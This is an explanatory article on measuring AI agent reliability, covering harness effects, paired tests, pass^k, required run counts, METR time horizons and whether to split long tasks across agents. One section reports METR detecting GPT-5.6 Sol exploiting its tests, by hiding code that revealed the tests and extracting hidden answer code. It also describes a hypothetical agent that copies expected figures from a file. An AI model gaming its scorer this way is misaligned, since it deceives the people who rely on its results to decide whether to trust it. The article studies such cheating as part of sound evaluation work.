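A better harness can greatly improve an untrained model's performance, so it is tempting to train an agent in a simple harness and improve the harness later. GPT-5 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, completed 28.1% of the household chores with the basic harness and 68.3% with the full one, although Kim and colleagues ran it only once.

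An agent trained in a basic harness may no longer benefit from a fuller one. The seven-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO in the basic harness scored 55.6% there and 55.4% after the researchers switched it to the full harness. The same model trained in the full harness scored 77.9%. With GiGPO the gap was smaller, 82.2% against 86.9%. A harness that helps one model may do nothing for another version of the same model, so a company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the harness.

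Published benchmark scores need the same caution. Suppose a benchmark's organisers publish two scores for one model on the same day. The model scores 60% with their standard harness and 95% with a harness that uses the developer's features for managing the model's context.

Both tests use the same model, so the 35-point difference would mean that one harness brings out the model's abilities much better than the other, not that there had been progress over time. It would be a mistake to treat 60% as the limit of what the model can do, or to expect 95% from a product that manages context differently.

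We also couldn't tell from the two scores which harness feature made the difference, or how much another company's model would gain from a harness built for it. Nor could we tell whether the model would struggle with renamed tools or a rambling request, since the tool names and the wording of the request stayed the same. The standard score is better for comparing models, because they all work under similar conditions. Someone deciding whether to use the model for a job should care more about which harness resembles their own, though quite possibly neither does.

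### Running a paired test

A user can look for these weaknesses by giving an agent two versions of the same task that differ in one respect. The company with the database reports could do it like this:

1. Choose about 40 past requests for which it already has the correct report, including some unusual ones.
2. Write a variant of each request that changes only the wording. Changes to the tools and the harness need separate sets of variants.
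3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the originals to check that each variant still contains everything needed to produce the same report. This check would have caught the missing labels in the rephrased distance request.
4. Run both versions several times with the same model, settings and limits, often enough to distinguish a real difference from luck.
5. Compare each request with its own variant before looking at the averages.

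Suppose the company runs every version ten times, and the agent succeeds in 78% of the original runs and 70% of the variant runs. Of the 40 pairs, the agent succeeds equally often on both versions in 26, more often with the new wording in two, and less often with it in 12. If the wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the drop is probably real.

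The individual pairs can be more informative than the average. Nine of the 12 might have lost one success each, while the other three, all tax reports, each fell from ten successes to one. The company would then have a serious problem with tax reports rather than a general problem with wording, and it could send those reports to a person while it investigates.

The company still doesn't know whether the agent is brittle or the new wording is harder for everyone. To find out, it needs to give the same pairs to others, such as two or three people who do this work and a couple of models from other developers. If the others do about as well on both versions and the agent does much worse on the variants, the agent is brittle. If everyone does worse by a similar amount, the variants are harder, and clearer requests would probably help more than a different agent. A developer who has the untrained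 model can also test it on the pairs, as Kim and colleagues did with their schemas.

It is better to compare the agent with people or models that do about equally well on the original tasks, because losses are hard to compare when the starting scores are very different. On the padded requests in the study by Lv and colleagues, the agent trained with reinforcement learning lost 30 points from a starting score of 91%, and the untrained model lost 15 points from 29%. Measured in points, training seems to have doubled the sensitivity. But the trained agent lost a third of its successes and the untrained model lost half, which suggests the opposite. Both calculations are correct, but the untrained model started too low to lose as many points as the trained agent could.

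For choosing an agent, the success rate on the version of the task it will handle in use matters more than the size of the drop. If users write long, chatty requests, an agent whose success rate falls from 82% to 75% on such requests is a better choice than one that falls from 91% to 61%, but the second is still far better than an untrained model that succeeds 14% of the time.

If an agent turns out to be brittle, the company can often change the agent's inputs. A short program could translate a supplier's new tool names back into the old ones, or a form could collect each request in a standard layout. The company should then run the same pairs again, because the translation may introduce new errors. Training on many different interfaces could remove more of the brittleness, but only someone who can train the model can do this.

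## Measuring where an agent can be relied on

A paired test can show that a new wording or tool makes an agent perform worse. The company also needs to know how often the agent will get its ordinary work right and which work it will get wrong, and one overall score can't measure both. The capability surface is too large to test completely, so the company has to choose which points to test and how often to test each one.

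### Planning the test

For the database reports, the company could proceed like this:

1. List the features of the work that vary and might affect success, such as the kind of report, the number of tables it draws on and who writes the request. A short list is best, since four features with three values each already give 81 combinations.
2. Draw past requests at random from each kind of report, with extra ones from kinds that are rare but expensive to get wrong. Note how often each kind occurs in the real work.
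3. Write down what counts as a correct report before running anything, and keep the model, harness, settings and limits the same throughout.
4. Run each request several times, starting from a fresh copy of the files.
5. Calculate a success rate for each request and each kind of report, and report the lowest rates along with the average.

Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

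| Kind of report | Share of the company's work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales | 70% | 99% |
| Stock levels | 20% | 92% |
| Tax | 10% | 60% |

The simple average of the three rates is 84%. The average weighted by how often each kind occurs is 94%, which is the better forecast of the agent's overall success. A reader can't tell from either average that 40% of the tax reports are wrong.

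*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses the same choice of weights for published benchmarks. In the paper's model, an AI makes larger errors in wide gaps in its knowledge than in narrow ones. Users run into wide gaps more often, so a benchmark that counts every gap once gives the wide ones too little weight. If gap widths vary as they would between randomly placed points, the average error users meet (measured as a variance) is twice the benchmark's average. The factor of two depends on those assumptions. Equal weights can also make an agent look worse than it is, as they did for the company's reports.

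### Measuring consistency

An average also hides how failures are distributed across tasks. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ. For a set of tasks, we average pass^k over the tasks.

| Success rates of two tasks | Average | Pass@2 | Pass^8 |
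|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 100% and 80% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The second pair has the higher pass^8 because one of its tasks never fails, so its average is (1 + 0.17) ÷ 2. It is also easier to manage, because the company can leave the reliable task to the agent and check every result of the other. In the first pair, either task may fail on any run.

Pass^8 suits a job that repeats, such as the same report every week for eight weeks, but not a batch of different jobs. If the agent does each task in a pair four times, the chance that all eight results are correct is 0.43 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second.

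A better way to estimate pass^k than raising the success rate to the power k is to find the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9 ÷ 45, or 0.20. Calculating 0.9⁸ instead gives 0.43. That method gives too high a figure on average, because it treats chance variation in the samples as real differences between tasks. The estimate of 0.20 is still very uncertain for a single task, but the errors tend to cancel over many tasks.

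*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) traces pass^k to tau-bench, a 2024 test of agents that use tools to deal with customers. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A shop could hardly have relied on it to handle every customer, but might have found a use for it by knowing which tasks it did dependably.

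Developers now publish similar figures for current models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model's success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it always answers the same five-eighths of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. It could be as high as about 91%, if every question is equally hard for the model and it gets any of them wrong about one time in eleven. A user would have to handle these two cases very differently, and could tell them apart only by looking at the results for individual questions.

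### How many runs are enough

A short record with no failures can be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. After 30 clean runs, the agent may still fail one time in ten. Claiming 99% reliability requires about 300 clean runs.

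| Success rate to establish | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The company should choose the number of runs in advance. If it stops as soon as the results look good, the bound no longer holds. If it changes the instructions after a failure, it is testing a different agent and has to start counting again.

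The bound also depends on how many different tasks the runs cover. If the company tests 40 reports ten times each and sees no failures, those 400 runs suggest a failure rate below 0.75% on these 40 reports, but they are much weaker evidence about other reports. If 5% of its reports always failed, a random sample of 40 would miss them all about 13% of the time, no matter how often the company repeated each test. A random sample of 300 different reports, run once each, would almost certainly include at least one that fails.

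New tasks are therefore better than repeats for estimating how often the agent will fail overall. Repeats are needed to find out whether it fails occasionally on every task or consistently on a few. A company that can afford 400 runs might run 100 reports four times each, then rerun the ones with mixed results. It also needs 300 clean runs for each group of tasks for which it wants to claim 99% reliability. If tax reports are a tenth of a random sample of 300, the company has only 30 of them, which can support a claim of about 90%.

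### The jaggedness profile and index

The company's test covers one agent and one line of work. To compare a model's abilities across different fields, we need a common scale, because 80% may be an excellent score on one test and a poor one on another. Morris and colleagues propose measuring each score against people's results:

*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A score of +1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues clip the scores, for example at +3 and −3, so that one very large advantage, such as a computer's speed at arithmetic, doesn't dominate the results. The set of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, *J*, is their standard deviation, so it is zero for a model whose clipped scores are all equal.

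The worked example uses two tests. The 2025 AIME has 15 questions, on which humans average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which humans average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME 2025 | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 | *z* | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

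With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores, which is (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2 = 1.50 for the older model and (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.91 for the newer one. The newer model has a smoother profile because it improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, where the older model was weak.

Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to show whether Gemini became smoother in general. The choice of tasks can even reverse the trend. If we add a third task at which both models are two standard deviations worse than people, the index is 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, so the newer model looks slightly more jagged.

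The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. Gemini 3 Pro was already within a point of full marks on AIME, so further progress could hardly show up there. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have *z*-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47. It would still count as jagged because human scores vary differently on the two tests. The comparison groups may also differ, since Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as an expert one.

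An index with a broad and stable set of tasks could help track a developer's models over time. The profile is more informative for someone choosing work for a model, because the index gives a perfect score of zero to a model that is equally bad at everything and doesn't identify which tasks a model is weak at.

### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues examined how reliability changes with a task's length and domain. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 for each combination of domain and length. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take at least two hours.

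The effect of length depended on the domain. The table shows the average partial credit, which is the share of each task that the agent completed, with more weight on important parts.

| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

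Software engineering was the best domain for short tasks and the worst for long ones, while the scores for document processing hardly changed. One reason is that human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Users sorting tasks by difficulty should therefore estimate the number of tool calls as well as the human time.

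Success on short tasks was also a weak guide to success on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but scored only 66.7% on the longest. MiniMax M2.5 scored 93.9% on the shortest and 82.8% on the longest. A single model's results could also differ between domains, which the averages don't show. On tasks longer than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 68.2% of those in web research and 12.1% of those in software engineering.

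Khanal and colleagues also calculated the ratio of the variance in results on long tasks to the variance on short ones. It was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the other six, and they recommend choosing models that have both a high ratio and a high success rate on long tasks. But the ratio adds little information to the success rates. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at a 50% success rate and zero at 100%, so a model that never failed a long task would have a ratio of zero. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded at 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. From that change alone, we would expect a ratio of about 2.4, close to the measured 2.6.

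In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers replaced those models in the main study. In any test, a company should count how many planned runs finished and check whether the missing ones were harder than the rest.

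The study covers no closed commercial models, and three attempts per task are too few to establish high reliability on any one task. It argues for pass^k, but its main results are single-attempt success rates and partial-credit scores. The differences between domains are large enough to take seriously, but the exact scores are specific to the models and tasks tested.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

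METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, summarises the effect of task length in a single number, the model's time horizon. This is the length of task at which the model would succeed at a stated rate. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer.

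The required success rate makes a great difference. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, while its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes METR's report. METR fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The two published horizons imply that *b* is about 0.81. The same curve then gives a 90% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few faulty ones.

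We shouldn't rely on this extrapolation either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily for longer ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

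Tasks at an agent's 50% horizon can have very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs at about a third, failed in all six at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each had a 50% success rate, pass^8 over the whole group would be about 0.33, compared with 0.004 if every task had a 50% success rate. Six runs are too few to show that an agent will always succeed at a task, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all six more than half the time.

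### How uncertain the horizons are

The estimates become less certain as models begin to solve the hardest tasks in the test. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 take eight hours or longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the model's upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

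The choice of tasks and the human timings add uncertainty. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. Errors in the human times may also inflate the leading models' horizons. One correction would lower them by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

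*How to game the METR plot* also points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the estimates it discusses, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers target in training. A longer horizon may therefore reflect better training coverage of these fields rather than general improvement.

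METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but starting from different levels. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore not a sound basis for deciding how long a contract review to give a model.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In one new task, models designed tests of AI abilities for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit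 the gap between engineering and research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found, though the summary isn't detailed enough to measure that gap.

### Success rates in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, coding agents used by the company's own researchers completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

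Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that required code for running finished models. *Research acceleration* doesn't give a separate horizon for each type, but the rates are too far apart for a single horizon to describe them all. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and testing environments. It also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from a different mix of tasks.

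Naam uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

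The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and methods of estimating human time all differ. METR's times come from people new to the project, and someone familiar with it might be up to ten times faster. That could explain much of the fifteenfold difference between four hours and 16 minutes. But METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences, most of which METR had acknowledged: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

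A company can avoid most of these difficulties by testing agents on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI did this in November. None of the six models it tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of general capability.

### When a model exploits the scorer

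All these measurements are valid only if a passing score means the agent did the work. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

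The 50% time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest estimate is hard to believe. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

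Each method measures something slightly different. Suppose the company's agent makes 40 attempts at its reports. In 24 it does the work correctly, in eight it copies the expected figures from a file that someone left in the test folder, and in the other eight it fails. Its success rate is 60% if the company counts copying as failure, 80% if it counts copying as success, and 75% (24 out of 32) if it discards the copied runs. The 60% is the right figure for deciding whether to trust the agent, because the file won't exist when the agent prepares next month's report.

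Even so, 60% may understate what the agent can do, since it might have done some of the eight reports honestly if it hadn't found the file. Discarding those runs doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent copies mostly on difficult reports, the remaining reports are easier than the real work. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, where discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

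More repeats won't expose the problem either. An agent that finds the file every time will have a perfect pass^8, and 300 such runs would appear to establish 99% reliability. Someone has to read a sample of the successful runs, especially on tasks where the agent did surprisingly well. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If the company finds copying, it should remove the file, run the affected reports again, and publish the number of copied runs beside the new success rate. It shouldn't assume the agent will copy equally often elsewhere, because METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

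## Deciding whether to split a long task

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and the simplest explanation is that every step is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
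|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 |

An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on each step can manage jobs ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. For this reason, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

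The calculation applies only when every step has to be right. If the company's agent converts 200 separate reports at 99% each, the chance that all of them are right is 13%, but the company can expect only about two bad reports and can redo those without touching the others. Errors are harder to fix when later steps build on earlier ones.

Splitting a long task helps only if it makes the steps more reliable or the errors easier to catch. Otherwise, errors compound just as they would with a single agent. Ten agents that each do ten steps at 99% reliability per step have the same 37% chance of success as one agent that does all 100.

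### Errors that agents repair and errors that lead to more

An agent may notice a mistake and fix it. If the agent in the example fixes half its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.5%, and it completes 100 steps 61% of the time instead of 37%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) examined a sample of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which had often repeated an action that didn't work. But agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, so we shouldn't expect them to fix many mistakes on jobs where errors stay hidden.

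The error rate can also rise as the job goes on. If it climbs steadily from 1% on the first step to 5% on the hundredth, the chance of completing all 100 falls to about 5%.

Sinha and colleagues found one reason a model's error rate can rise during a long task. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge the task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make mistakes when their context already contained their own earlier mistakes, and the length of the context didn't fully explain this. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

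Splitting a long task may help because an agent with a fresh context doesn't see its predecessor's failed attempts, so it can't imitate them. But it still receives any wrong result included in the handoff.

### Does the risk change during a task?

Replacing an agent halfway through a long task looks sensible if agents become less reliable as they go on, but if they become more reliable, it discards one that has got past the hard part. Researchers have tried to determine which happens using METR's time-horizon data.

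In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest possibility, a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time, given that the agent hasn't failed yet. If it is constant, the 50% horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks:

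success rate = 0.5^(length of task ÷ 50% horizon)

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR measured 80% horizons that were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the agents failed more often on short tasks than the model predicts. For example, GPT-5's measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the model predicts about 44 minutes.

Later work tried curves in which the hazard can rise or fall. Hamilton found that a falling hazard fitted the leading models better, and Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that an agent's hazard declines as the task goes on (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

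Zhao shows that the data can't support that conclusion either. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task. The average success rate is 59% on one-hour tasks, 47% on two-hour tasks and 41% on three-hour tasks. It therefore looks as if 41% of attempts fail in the first hour, 21% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and only 11% of those still left fail in the third. The risk seems to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the attempts that remain are mostly on easy ones.

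Comparing repeated short runs with one long run gives more information. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. In the example, the agent succeeds in both one-hour runs 47% of the time, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises within a task, the agent is more likely to succeed in both short runs than in one long run, because the short runs avoid the riskier second hour.

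Zhao applied this test to METR's individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in an earlier edition of METR's tests, the results suggested a hazard that rises at least part of the time. In the newer edition, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

Even the clearer result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never ran the same task at two lengths, and Zhao notes that the pattern could also appear if human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. A company therefore can't use time horizons to decide whether to replace its agent halfway through a job, and has to test the same job at different lengths instead.

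### The case for a single agent

Two groups have proved that, under ideal conditions, splitting can't help. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the right answer *Y*, everything in the single agent's context *C*, and the messages that agents in a team pass to each other *M*. The team writes its messages from the context, so they can't reveal more about the answer than the context does. In the notation of information theory,

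*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. This result is the data processing inequality. It follows that the single agent's lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's. Whatever the last member of a team does with the messages, a single agent could do by writing the same messages to itself and following the same rule. It could also go back to the original whenever a message left something out.

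Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including one that worked in sequence and one that debated. Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the same kind of team 37.0%, but Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning. The single agent's lead at 500 tokens is slight, so the stronger finding is that teams gained little without extra computing time.

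*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that any network of agents in which work flows forward without loops can do no better than a central decision maker that has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. An extra agent can help if it brings in new evidence, such as a database lookup or a test result. A planner, a worker and a critic that all read the same documents mostly rework the same evidence, and each message between them may lose some of it.

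These results assume that an agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and show that the inequality no longer guarantees a win for the single agent when part of its context becomes unusable. A good summary of the full context may then contain more information than the agent can recover from the damaged one. When they deliberately corrupted the contexts heavily, the team outperformed the single agent. *PACE* (2026) adds that teams can also avoid the limit when a job needs separate contexts or several tools running in parallel.

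### The case for more agents

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove what looks like the opposite. Their task has *d* steps, and an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, so a single agent succeeds with probability *s*ᵈ. In the team, *N* agents answer independently. Another agent then picks out a right answer with probability *r*, provided that at least one of them has found it. If this happens at every step, the team succeeds with probability

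[*r*(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)]ᵈ

Suppose *s* is 90%, *r* is 98% and the team has three agents. The team gets each step right about 97.9% of the time. Over 20 steps, the team succeeds 65% of the time and the single agent 12%, a ratio of about 5. Over 50 steps, the rates are 35% and 0.5%, a ratio of about 67. The ratio grows without limit as the task gets longer, provided the team's success rate per step is higher than the single agent's.

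Tang and colleagues also ran experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and creative writing. A team of debating agents gained more on longer tasks, as predicted. But the mathematics problems had depths of only two to four, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with 50 steps.

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about computing time. Tran and Kiela give the team and the single agent the same amount, while Tang and colleagues give the team *N* attempts at every step and the single agent one. The team's advantage comes from those extra attempts, and its members never divide the job. The advantage also depends on the members failing independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model.

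Both theorems assume that the single agent works as well with a full context as with a nearly empty one, and this is the important assumption when deciding whether to split a job. If it is true, giving each agent less to read gains nothing. If accuracy instead falls as the context fills, a fresh agent has an advantage that may outweigh the information lost in the handoff.

### Where splitting starts to pay

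*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula. It measures the risk of a step as −ln(the probability that the step succeeds), so the risks of successive steps add up. When failure is unlikely, this is close to the failure rate, so a step that fails 1% of the time has a risk of about 0.01. A whole job with a total risk of *G* succeeds with probability e^(−*G*).

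Suppose each token in the context adds *λ* to the cost of a step. Every agent's context includes the task description, and each step adds *k* tokens. A single agent keeps everything it has produced in its context, so each step costs *λk* more than the last.

Now suppose a fresh agent does each step. It starts from a summary of *s* tokens, so its context stays small and its cost per step stays the same. But every handoff adds a cost of *h*, the extra risk from having a summary instead of the full history. At step *t*, the single agent's context is larger than the fresh agent's by *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* tokens, so replacing it avoids a cost of

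*λ*[*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*]

Early in the job this is less than *h*, and each handoff makes success less likely. Later it is more than *h*, and each handoff helps. The split system wins overall once the later gains have paid for the earlier losses. Adding up the avoided costs over *L* steps and subtracting *L* − 1 handoffs gives

advantage of splitting = (*L* − 1)(*λkL*/2 − *λs* − *h*)

This is positive when *L* is greater than 2(*h* + *λs*) ÷ (*λk*). A larger handoff penalty or a longer summary raises this threshold. Steps that add more text lower it, as does a model whose accuracy falls faster as context grows. If context doesn't affect accuracy, *λ* is zero and *L* never reaches the threshold, which is the result Tran and Kiela proved.

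### A ledger with 100 transactions

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose these values because they look plausible, and didn't measure them:

- The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300.
- A step costs 0.002 plus 0.000005 for each token in the context.
- Each handoff costs 0.02.

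For the single agent, transaction *t* adds 0.007 + 0.002*t* to the negative natural log of the probability that the whole task succeeds. Its failure rate is just under 1% on the first transaction, about 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the hundredth. A fresh agent that handles one transaction always has 1,700 tokens in its context, so it adds 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff. From the 12th transaction onwards, the single agent adds more per transaction than a replacement would, even counting the handoff. The replacements' total stays higher until the 22nd transaction, since 2(0.02 + 0.0015) ÷ 0.002 is 21.5. At that length both systems succeed about 52% of the time, so the choice hardly matters for tasks of around 22 transactions.

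It matters a great deal for a longer ledger. The table applies the same formulas to 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Number of agents | Total cost | Chance of a correct ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.03 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 50 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 5 | 20 | 1.82 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 2 | 5.90 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 10.80 | 0.002% |

A hundred agents and a single agent both do badly, because a hundred agents need 99 handoffs and a single agent works with an enormous context by the end. The best number of steps per agent on a long job is roughly √(2*h* ÷ (*λk*)), which is 4.5 here. Splitting a job into five transactions per agent starts to beat a single agent at eight transactions, compared with 22 for one transaction per agent. A company that tried only one transaction per agent might wrongly conclude that its jobs were too short to divide.

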